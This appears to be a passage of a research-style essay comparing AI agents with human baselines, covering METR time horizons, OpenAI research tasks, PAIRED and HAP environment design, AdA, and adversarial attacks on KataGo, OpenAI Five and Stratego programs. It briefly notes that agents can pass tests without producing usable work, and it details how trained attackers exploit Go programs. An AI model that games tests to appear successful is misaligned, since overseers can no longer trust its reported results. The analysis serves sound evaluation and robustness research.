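The human times, however, cover the whole job, including the tests and documentation that the maintainers had to write before their changes were acceptable. Automatic scoring therefore compares an agent's partial work with the time a person needed for complete work. On the part the tests measured, the agent did about as well as expected from its time horizon, which was then about an hour.

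METR's result is based on too few submissions to show how large the difference usually is. No successes in 15 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%, and none among the four that passed is compatible with a rate of about 50%. Both projects also have unusually high standards, METR used a basic harness, and the model is far behind current ones. The experiment is still good evidence that a submission can pass tests without being fit to use, and that training a model to pass tests may improve its test results more than its work's fitness for use.

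### Work that needs judgement

Some work has no tests to pass. Kinniment and colleagues included two examples in METR's November 2026 update. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR researchers rated, and models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review report, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

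The same summary reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is unclear how a design can be above the bar and still not be useful. The bar may be lower than what the staff would want to use, but this can't be confirmed from a secondhand account. Either way, the models have improved but remain much weaker at designing evaluations than at long programming tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that, according to the same update, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

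METR (2026) found a similar pattern inside AI companies. Its June progress report describes agents that complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress is easy to check, as in optimisation or finding security flaws. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary will do.

A human baseline for judgement is also harder to make. The experts who rate an evaluation design have to agree on what makes one good, and they may not know whether a design is good until someone has used it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

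### OpenAI's own research tasks

A company can avoid some of these problems by recording how agents do on the work its staff actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

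Success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories of work between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

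These differences make the overall trend hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports. If researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, at the success rates above, and monitoring grew from 10% to 50% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation can also hide real improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

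Despite the agents' failures, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, Infobae reports. An agent that fails half its tasks can still save time if its failures are easy to notice and correct. But some work that looks finished contains mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar.

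### Do benchmarks overstate agents' time horizons?

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), argues that METR's chart and forecasts based on it badly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Using OpenAI's and Google's own data, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding benchmark-based figures are, by his estimate, 33 and 41 times as long.

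Those ratios imply 80% time horizons of roughly nine and six hours, neither of which METR measured. Naam's comparison uses a rule of thumb that links METR's results to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The longest 80% horizon METR measured on its January 2026 suite was 3.1 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, though the models in use by October were newer.

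The 16-minute figure also depends on estimates, because OpenAI estimated how long the tasks take people rather than measuring it. In METR's small check of SWE-bench Verified, people took more than twice as long on the shortest problems as the labels suggested. Correcting an error of that size would roughly double a short horizon.

Naam has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. OpenAI's October rates give a rough estimate of the effect of such tasks. A curve like METR's, drawn through 46% at about 2.8 hours and 35% at about 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges), gives these results.

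| Share of tasks that nobody could complete | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

The first row matches Naam's adjusted 16 minutes only by coincidence, since he had more data. But the table shows how sensitive an 80% horizon is to a few impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent cannot succeed on more than 80% of them. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, while a researcher at work may not know that a request is impossible until the agent has failed. Still, a twofold or threefold effect cannot explain a ratio of 33.

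Familiarity with the work may explain much more of the gap. METR bases its horizons on people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, then each hour in them represents more work than an hour in METR's. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. Dividing the 33-fold gap by those numbers reduces it to about two- to sevenfold. Naam mentions a possible tenfold difference of this kind and notes that his ratios are larger. But the 5-to-18 range comes from a few very short issues, so it may be too high for longer tasks.

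Naam also says that horizons at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. He bases this on 80% success. The same rough method, applied to OpenAI's March and October rates without adjusting for impossible tasks, gives two very different trends depending on the success level chosen.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
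| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

On OpenAI's real tasks, the 50% time horizon doubled only a little more slowly than METR's recent rate of about once every 129 days, but the 80% horizon grew far more slowly. Two success rates per month are too few to determine the curve's shape, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Changes in what researchers delegated could also have flattened the October curve. But agents may really have become much better at hard tasks while still failing some easy ones, which would limit how much work people can delegate without checking it.

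Part of Naam's gap probably comes from differences between benchmark tasks and real work. Witkin quotes METR's list of how its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score every task, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon of eight hours does not mean an agent can do a researcher's daily work, but his ratios also reflect differences in how each side counts human time. OpenAI could separate the two effects by timing some of its own researchers and some outside contractors on a random sample of the tasks it now gives to agents.

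## Environments generated to make agents fail

Most tasks in software and research come from work that people already do, so somebody can usually complete them. When a program generates the tasks, there may be some that nobody can complete. In one form of training, a generator builds environments for an agent to solve and changes them as the agent improves, so that the agent keeps meeting tasks it cannot yet do. Developers hope this will prepare the agent for environments they did not foresee.

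*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) tested this with mazes. Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid inside a border. The generator places the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 window, so it has to explore.

### Why rewarding failure produces impossible mazes

The simplest generator places walls at random. These walls rarely form anything like a maze, and the difficulty does not rise as the agent improves.

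Developers can instead reward the generator whenever the agent scores badly, which researchers call minimax training. In a maze, the surest way for the generator to succeed is to wall off the goal, because the agent might find the goal by luck in any solvable maze. The agent then learns nothing, since everything it tries earns zero. A board-game opponent cannot alter the task this way, because the rules fix the starting position and the legal moves.

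Dennis and colleagues trained agents this way, and the agents learned to solve mazes only about as long as those solved by agents trained with randomly placed walls. The problem was worse for a simulated hopping robot whose joints the adversary pushed on. Once the adversary could push at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

### Estimating regret with a second agent

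Regret is the difference between the best return achievable in an environment and the return the agent obtained. A maze whose goal is walled off has zero regret, because no agent could have done better. A generator rewarded for regret therefore gains nothing from impossible mazes. But nobody knows the best achievable return in a new environment without solving it.

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the method that Dennis and colleagues propose, estimates regret with a second agent. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to train. The antagonist attempts the same mazes and is on the generator's side:

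regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

U is the total reward an agent earns in the maze. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

An agent that reaches the goal at step M, with a limit of T steps, earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and one that fails earns 0. The table applies this formula to four invented mazes with a 250-step limit.

| Maze | Antagonist's reward | Protagonist's reward | Generator's reward for failure | Generator's reward for regret |
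|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, both reach the goal in 10 steps | 0.964 | 0.964 | −0.964 | 0 |
| Short maze, only the antagonist solves it, in 25 steps | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Long maze, only the antagonist solves it, in 125 steps | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator rewarded for failure earns the same reward for each of the last three mazes, so its reward doesn't favor a solvable one. A generator rewarded for regret earns the most for the short maze, the easiest one that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the regret disappears and the generator has to build a harder one to earn more reward.

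In practice, both agents try each maze several times, and PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best. Suppose each agent solves a maze half the time and earns a reward of 0.9 when it does. With four attempts each, the antagonist's best result averages 0.84 and the protagonist's average is 0.45, so the estimated regret is 0.39 even though the agents are equally good. A positive estimate is right here because the maze allows a reward of at least 0.9, which makes the protagonist's true regret at least 0.45.

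Minimising the largest regret can also favour a different agent from maximising the average score. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five environments, where a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 in all five, while another scores 100 in four and 0 in the fifth. The second policy has the higher average, 80 against 75, but its largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the policy that always succeeds.

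PAIRED depends on the antagonist's ability. If neither agent can solve a maze, the estimated regret is zero, whether the maze is impossible or too hard for both. The generator therefore gets no reward for solvable mazes that are too hard for the antagonist. Some later methods don't use a learned generator. According to *Enhancing the Hierarchical Environment Design via Generative Trajectory Modeling* (2023), they create environments at random and train on those with high estimated regret, but they explore large sets of possible environments inefficiently.

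### Mazes without a human baseline

After training, Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on unfamiliar mazes. A person had designed the hardest ones to be challenging. The table shows success rates on two of them, based on ten trials for each of five training runs.

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Generator rewarded for failure | 10% | 0% |
| Random walls | 0% | 0% |

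These results are good evidence that PAIRED trains better maze solvers than the other two methods. They don't show how good its agents are by human standards, because Dennis and colleagues did not test people on the mazes. The agent's 18% success rate on Maze would be a serious weakness if nearly everyone could solve it within the step limit, but close to human level if only one person in five could.

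People in a human baseline would need the same 5-by-5 window and step limit as the agent, since finding a route on a full map is much easier. Collecting the baseline would take fairly little time. If ten people each tried 100 generated mazes at two minutes a maze, they would need a total of about 33 hours, roughly as long as four full-length attempts at METR's eight-hour tasks.

### What human attempts add

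A path-finding program can check whether a simple maze can be solved. Environments with hidden rules or many moving objects are harder to check by program, but a single human success proves that such a task is solvable. Human failures are weaker evidence that a task is unsolvable, because if ten people try it and all fail, the success rate among similar people could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

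| | Agent solves the task | Agent fails the task |
|---|---|---|
| **People solve it** | The task is solvable. Times and numbers of actions can show who is more efficient, but the agent may be using a shortcut. | The task is solvable, so the agent lacks something that people have, or its view, controls or harness put it at a disadvantage. |
| **People fail it** | The task is solvable. The agent has an ability these people lack, or the controls or time limit held them back. | The task may be impossible or just very hard. Researchers need a solver, stronger players or more time to find out. |

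Human solve times are most useful for tasks that people solve and the agent fails. Suppose an agent fails two mazes in all 20 runs. People typically solve the first in 40 seconds, while the second takes them 25 minutes and half of them give up. Both mazes are solvable, but only the failure on the first suggests a weakness particular to this agent, because the second is hard for people too.

The way a generator selects tasks can also create a gap between people and agents that are equally good overall. Suppose people and an agent each solve 80 of 100 tasks, and whether people solve a task is unrelated to whether the agent does. On average, both solve the same 64 tasks, only the people solve 16, only the agent solves 16, and neither solves 4. If a generator keeps the 20 tasks that the agent failed, people solve 16 of them, so people score 80% and the agent scores 0%. A generator that kept the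 tasks that people failed would produce the opposite result.

Removing the tasks that people fail also favours people. In the same example, this leaves 80 tasks, of which people solve all and the agent solves 80%. ARC-AGI-3's rule that at least two people must complete each environment has the same effect, because it excludes environments that agents can solve but people cannot.

Tasks chosen to make an agent fail are useful for finding its weaknesses, but not for judging whether the agent or humans are better overall. For that, researchers need to test both on tasks chosen without regard to who succeeds at them. They should also rerun the agent on the tasks it failed, because some of those failures may have been bad luck.

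### Heterogeneous Adversarial Play

*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, includes human results for a similar kind of training. In its method, HAP, a teacher network selects tasks from a fixed list and a student agent attempts them. The teacher does not build new environments.

The student's expected return is the sum over all tasks of p(T) × R(T), where p(T) is the probability that the teacher sets task T and R(T) is the student's average return on it. The student learns to increase this sum, and the teacher learns to reduce it. If the student earns 0.9 on an easy task and 0.2 on a hard one, and the teacher sets them equally often, the expected return is 0.55. If the teacher sets the hard task 80% of the time, it falls to 0.34. As the student gets better at the hard task, the teacher gains less from setting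 it.

This objective rewards the teacher for the student's failure, as in minimax training. The fixed list prevents the teacher from making a task impossible, but it can still keep setting tasks that are far too hard to learn from. The HAP researchers found that training sometimes collapsed because of the teacher's choices. They added three safeguards:

- The student first explores every task without the teacher.
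- The teacher gets a bonus for spreading its choices across tasks.
- Every task keeps a minimum probability of selection.

Without the bonus, success on the hardest grid tasks fell from 20% to 11%. Without the minimum, the student often failed to learn even the easy tasks.

The researchers used three environments. Minigrid is a set of small grid worlds with tasks ranging from easy ones, such as crossing an empty room, to hard ones, such as passing through a series of closed doors or collecting every object in several rooms. In CRAFT, players gather materials and turn them into tools and other objects. Crafter is an open world inspired by the game Minecraft, and the researchers removed the need to survive from Crafter.

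The human baseline comes from 18 people with at least a bachelor's degree, who received training and passed a qualifying test. The last column below gives the agent's success rate divided by theirs.

| Environment and difficulty | HAP agent | People | Agent as a share of human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, easy | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Minigrid, middle | 46% | 78% | 59% |
| Minigrid, hard | 20% | 46% | 43% |
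| Minigrid, overall | 52.7% | 74.7% | 71% |
| CRAFT, easy | 88% | 94% | 94% |
| CRAFT, middle | 63% | 86% | 73% |
| CRAFT, hard | 31% | 66% | 47% |
| CRAFT, overall | 56.2% | 80.2% | 70% |
| Crafter, easy | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| Crafter, middle | 68% | 82% | 83% |
| Crafter, hard | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Crafter, overall | 72.3% | 85% | 85% |

HAP reached 43% of human performance on the hard Minigrid tasks and 71% on all Minigrid tasks together. The paper incorrectly gives 71% as the figure for the challenging tasks.

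As tasks got harder, human performance fell less than the agent's in all three environments. The paper describes human performance as relatively stable, but it was not stable in Minigrid, where people's success rate fell from 100% to 46%.

The sample is large enough to show this fall. If each of the 18 people tried both hard Minigrid tasks once, the 46% result would have a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points, putting the true rate for similar people between about 30% and 62%, well below 100%. The agent's 20% would then be between a third and two-thirds of the human rate, a range that still excludes 71%.

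Eighteen trained people who passed a test are a reasonable reference for skilled play, but their results cannot show how stable the performance of people in general would be. The results also lack solve times, so when both people and agents do worse on the hard tasks, it is unclear whether those tasks require more thought or just more steps, each with a chance of error.

The size of the gap between the agent and people in Crafter depends on the measure. An appendix reports that in the easier version without survival, the agent earned a total reward of 15.2, which is 85% of the 17.8 that people earned. On Crafter's percentage score, the agent got 25.1% and people got 60.5%, so the agent reached 41% of the human result.

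A separate experiment tested whether HAP's way of choosing tasks also helps people learn. Each of 30 people recruited through Prolific received no tutorial, a tutorial written by experts, or one that HAP adapted to their mistakes. Both tutorials sped up early learning, and the two tutorial groups reached similar final scores.

This experiment also limited the advantage people get from everyday knowledge. The researchers replaced the game's icons with symbols with no obvious meaning and gave most controls names such as "Button 1". People without a tutorial had to discover what a key or a door did, much as an untrained agent does. The 18 experts were a different group, so this experiment does not make the success rates in the table a fairer comparison.

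### AdA and people learning over repeated trials

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, compares how quickly people and an agent improve at an unfamiliar task. The agent, AdA, acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world where objects follow rules that may be hidden. For example, two objects that come close together may vanish and leave a new one in their place. The player has to find out which combinations produce the object needed for the goal and which destroy something essential.

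AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. The training program estimated regret from the errors in AdA's predictions of its own future reward, without using a second agent, and kept returning to tasks where those errors were large. An impossible task should soon drop out under this rule, because the agent learns to predict zero reward and its errors shrink. Agents trained this way did better on new tasks than agents trained on randomly chosen tasks.

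For the human comparison, the team wrote 30 new tasks by hand and recruited 100 people. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the rules of the world. They then attempted each of the 30 tasks for one, two, three, five or eight trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world reset between trials, but players could remember earlier trials. Because people can't forget a task and start again, each person did a given task under only one of the five trial counts. This left about 19 people for each combination of task and trial count.

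The score is the reward on the last trial, divided by the reward of a version of AdA with extra training on these tasks. The median scores of AdA and the people both rose with more trials, and AdA's rose at least as steeply. This is good evidence that AdA can learn a new task of this kind within a few minutes, as people do.

The absolute scores are harder to compare because people reported lag, which may have lowered theirs. The team therefore also plotted each side's results as a share of its own maximum, but that compares only the pattern of improvement. If an agent rose from 0.4 to 0.8 and people from 0.2 to 0.4, their curves would look identical.

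People also saw a much sharper image than AdA did and had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each trial. AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play even if each step is a single frame at 30 frames a second. The comparison therefore shows that people and AdA learned a new task at similar speeds after very different amounts of preparation.

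The human results also provide little evidence about how people perform on generated tasks. The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks but gave people only the handwritten tasks, which it had designed to be intuitive to humans. It explains that people may find an arbitrary generated task difficult to understand.

People and AdA both improved on most of the handwritten tasks, but on a few, only one of them succeeded. People could solve Spacer Tool, for example, but AdA could not. In this task, touching or lifting either of two objects destroys it, so the player has to push them together with a third. The human results show that the task is solvable, and the team notes that using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand. AdA therefore probably failed because of a gap in its training, which the team could check by adding more training tasks that require tools.

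AdA could solve a version of Small Workstation that people could not. The player has to combine eight objects on top of a high plateau, where a careless push sends one over the edge. All the rules are visible, so players don't have to discover them, and the team thinks people failed because the task is hard to control. If so, AdA was better at handling the objects, not at working out what to do. A version that let people choose objects and destinations from a menu could test this.

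## Agents that beat strong humans and lose to weak strategies

A generator works against an agent by choosing its tasks, while in a two-player game the adversary is the other player. The usual human baseline for such a game is a match against strong players. Some agents win these matches easily but lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

A player's win rate is the share of games the player wins, with a draw usually counting as half. It depends on the opponents' strength, so many games use ratings that take this into account. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

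expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and A's expected score is 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. Players gain points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose points when they score less.

Ratings also predict results between players who have never met, but these predictions can be poor when they rely on a chain of other players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated the strength of a copy of DeepMind's Go program AlphaZero that had never played a person. The estimate used its results against weaker programs whose level among human players was roughly known. Three versions of the calculation gave ratings of 3,813, 3,419 and 3,174, while the best human had 3,845. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's expected score against that person is 0.45 on the highest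 estimate and 0.02 on the lowest.

### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much an opponent can gain by playing the best possible reply to a fixed strategy. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates it as the increase in payoff each player would get by switching from their current strategy to the best reply, averaged over the players. The result is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

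Suppose the members of a rock-paper-scissors club play scissors 90% of the time and rock and paper 5% each. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

| Program's strategy | Expected score against the club (draws count half) | Exploitability, in points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.925 | 1 |
| Rock 80%, paper 10%, scissors 10% | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Each a third of the time, at random | 0.5 | 0 |

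The program that always plays rock does as well as a player rated about 436 Elo points above the club, but anyone who notices the pattern can win every round with paper. A program can therefore have a high win rate against people and still lose every round to the right strategy, because those people may never try it. The random program cannot be exploited, but it only breaks even against players who make obvious mistakes.

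An agent can lose a game to a weak player without being exploitable. Obscuro, a program for a form of chess in which players cannot see the whole board, occasionally plays an opening that loses in two moves. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) points out that any player, however weak, can therefore beat it now and then. An opponent who repeats the winning moves will usually fail, because Obscuro varies its play.

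In a game as large as Go, nobody can calculate the best strategy against an agent, so researchers train an attacker against a fixed copy of it. The attacker's success is a lower bound on how well an opponent can do, since a better attacker may exist.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. Even with no search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player.

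The attacker used a similar training method, but played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could not see the numbers inside the network, and it had to follow the normal rules of Go. It began by playing randomly against an early version of KataGo, then faced stronger versions and more search as its win rate rose.

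The first attacker needed only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

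The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired version, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This attacker did not depend on early passes. The table shows its results against the original, unrepaired KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
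| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker's win rate at that setting comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%, but the attacker clearly wins more often than it loses.

### How the attacker wins

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. If the opponent fills every empty crossing next to a group, the group comes off the board. A player can make a group permanently safe by enclosing two separate empty spaces, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

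The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, then surrounds the ring from the outside. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of adjacent empty points. A competent person would see the danger and rescue the ring, but KataGo acts too late. The attacker captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

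The attacker is otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the plan without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used the plan against several other leading Go programs.

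### What the cycle shows about competence

KataGo beats experts, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle. A win rate of 97.3% would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human player, including the amateurs who beat it.

Despite its weakness against the cycle, KataGo chooses better moves than any person in ordinary positions. But it seems to judge whether a group is safe by a rule that works for the shapes common in its own games and fails for rings, much as agents can learn shortcuts in Atari games. An amateur who checks whether a ring has any safe space left applies a more general rule, although the amateur is far weaker at almost everything else in Go.

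KataGo does better against a weak strategy when it searches more, so part of the failure is a limit on performance. But it still loses most of these games when it searches for over an hour per move, which suggests that it also lacks a competence that amateurs have.

The human baseline did not reveal this weakness. People had used KataGo as an opponent and study partner since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's opponents were trying to play good Go, and a good player has little reason to let a small group be surrounded.

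### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a threatened ring. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even at only 32 visits. After further training, however, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation on the same plan.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others, and trained new attackers for each.

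| Repair | Attackers' win rates against the repaired program |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, version of December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions in training, version of May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The December 2023 version also had a new weakness unrelated to rings. An attacker could get it to give away two stones in a way that later brought a dead group back to life. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

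The nine-round repair alternated between training the program against an attacker and training the attacker against the repaired program. The final program lost a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. But the last attacker, which used 26% as much computing as the program, won 42% of games at the highest search setting. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

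Tseng and colleagues used the vision transformer to test an explanation from KataGo's developer, who suspected that the original type of network failed on large groups because it judged groups by local patterns. With enough search, the new program played as well as top humans, but it failed too, so the network type is an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that plays only against itself has an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never learn that a ring can be captured.

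The repairs made successful attacks harder, and each one worked against the attack it was built for. But Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that no opponent could lead into game-losing mistakes a person would avoid, and none of the repairs produced one. A human player could stop the new ring attacks about as easily as the old one.

Finding attacks also takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round repair, it took 18 times as much as training the program to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that might reduce the computing needed by searching directly for situations an agent handles badly, without training an attacker.

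The problem also occurs outside Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an attacker against fixed agents in a fighting game. The attacker beat one agent 96% or 91% of the time, depending on the side. Training against a range of opponents made agents harder to exploit, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying defensive and timing low kicks well.

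### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI tested for this kind of weakness by letting thousands of people look for one in OpenAI Five, its agent for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy a building in each other's base. An earlier OpenAI program for one-on-one play had shown why such a test was needed. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* reports that a top professional called that program "unbeatable". When players at an event had more than 1,000 games to beat it by any means, they found three types of successful exploit. One was to lead dozens of the game's computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the program's defences fell.

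OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. OG had chosen an unusual line-up to exploit the program's supposed weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them and lost 42, to 29 different teams.

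The 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Without these games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%.

One team won ten games in a row. With the average 0.6% chance of winning each game, such a streak would be practically impossible, and even with a 50% chance it would happen only once in 1,024 attempts. The team had evidently found a plan that worked, and OpenAI Five could not adapt between games because its learning was switched off, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

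ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes the players' plan. They avoided large fights and advanced along one of the map's three routes at a time. They kept their own buildings hard to damage by intercepting enemy soldiers before they reached the base. They also used invisibility to escape and bought items that destroy buildings quickly. OpenAI Five did not defend its main building well once it was exposed.

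Unlike the plan against KataGo, this one may have needed considerable skill. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that only 115 people beat the program in competitive games, and most were in the game's highest rank. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. This is good evidence that the program lacked the simplest weaknesses, but teams played an average of only 2.3 games each, so most had little chance to develop a plan. The overall win rate therefore mainly reflects how the program did against people who were new to it.

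### A few strong opponents

Stratego is the opposite case, with one expert and many games. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns an enemy piece's type only when that piece fights. Predictable players are easy to exploit, so good play requires some randomness, as in rock-paper-scissors.

In 2022, DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash played 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest website for the game, and placed third behind two human players. DeepMind (2022) described its play as very hard to exploit because training brings it close to a Nash equilibrium.

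*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a match between a newer program, Ataraxos, and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 85%, equal to an Elo lead of about 300 points. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego, partly because the randomness can narrow the margin between players.

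The 20 games took three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to prepare. He knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee. If he had found, halfway through, a plan that won 80% of games, he would probably have won about eight of the last ten. He won only one game in the whole match, so he almost certainly found no such plan.

Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship, which shows it can handle a range of styles. Neither result rules out a weakness like KataGo's, which people had not found in years of play, so a trained attacker would be a stronger test.

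Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered an agent in the public rankings of an online strategy game for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. In matches this long, a person who wins more often towards the end may be learning to exploit the agent, even if the agent stays ahead overall.

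### Equal conditions

A match measures the quality of decisions only if both sides have similar chances to see, act and prepare. Speed matters less in Go and Stratego, where players take turns, than in Dota 2, where both sides act at the same time. The Dota 2 conditions also differed between humans and agents in several ways.

| Condition | OpenAI Five | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 217 milliseconds on average | About 250 milliseconds for a typical person |
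| Actions | Up to 7.5 decisions a second for each hero | Limited by the mouse and keyboard |
| View of the game | About 16,000 values at once, read directly from the game | A screen, with some information only a click away |
| Learning during the public matches | None | Players could study earlier games and share ideas |

The difference in reaction time is about one frame of the game. Berner and colleagues had no reliable reaction times for professionals, who may react faster than a typical person. But the program's reaction time stayed the same however much was happening, while a person may slow down under pressure.

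The difference in what each side could see probably mattered more. A person looking at one fight may miss an attack elsewhere, while the agent received all its information at every step. Berner and colleagues don't think this introduced significant bias, but they report no matches that tested it. Researchers could test it by giving the agent only the part of the map that a person would have on screen and delaying its actions.

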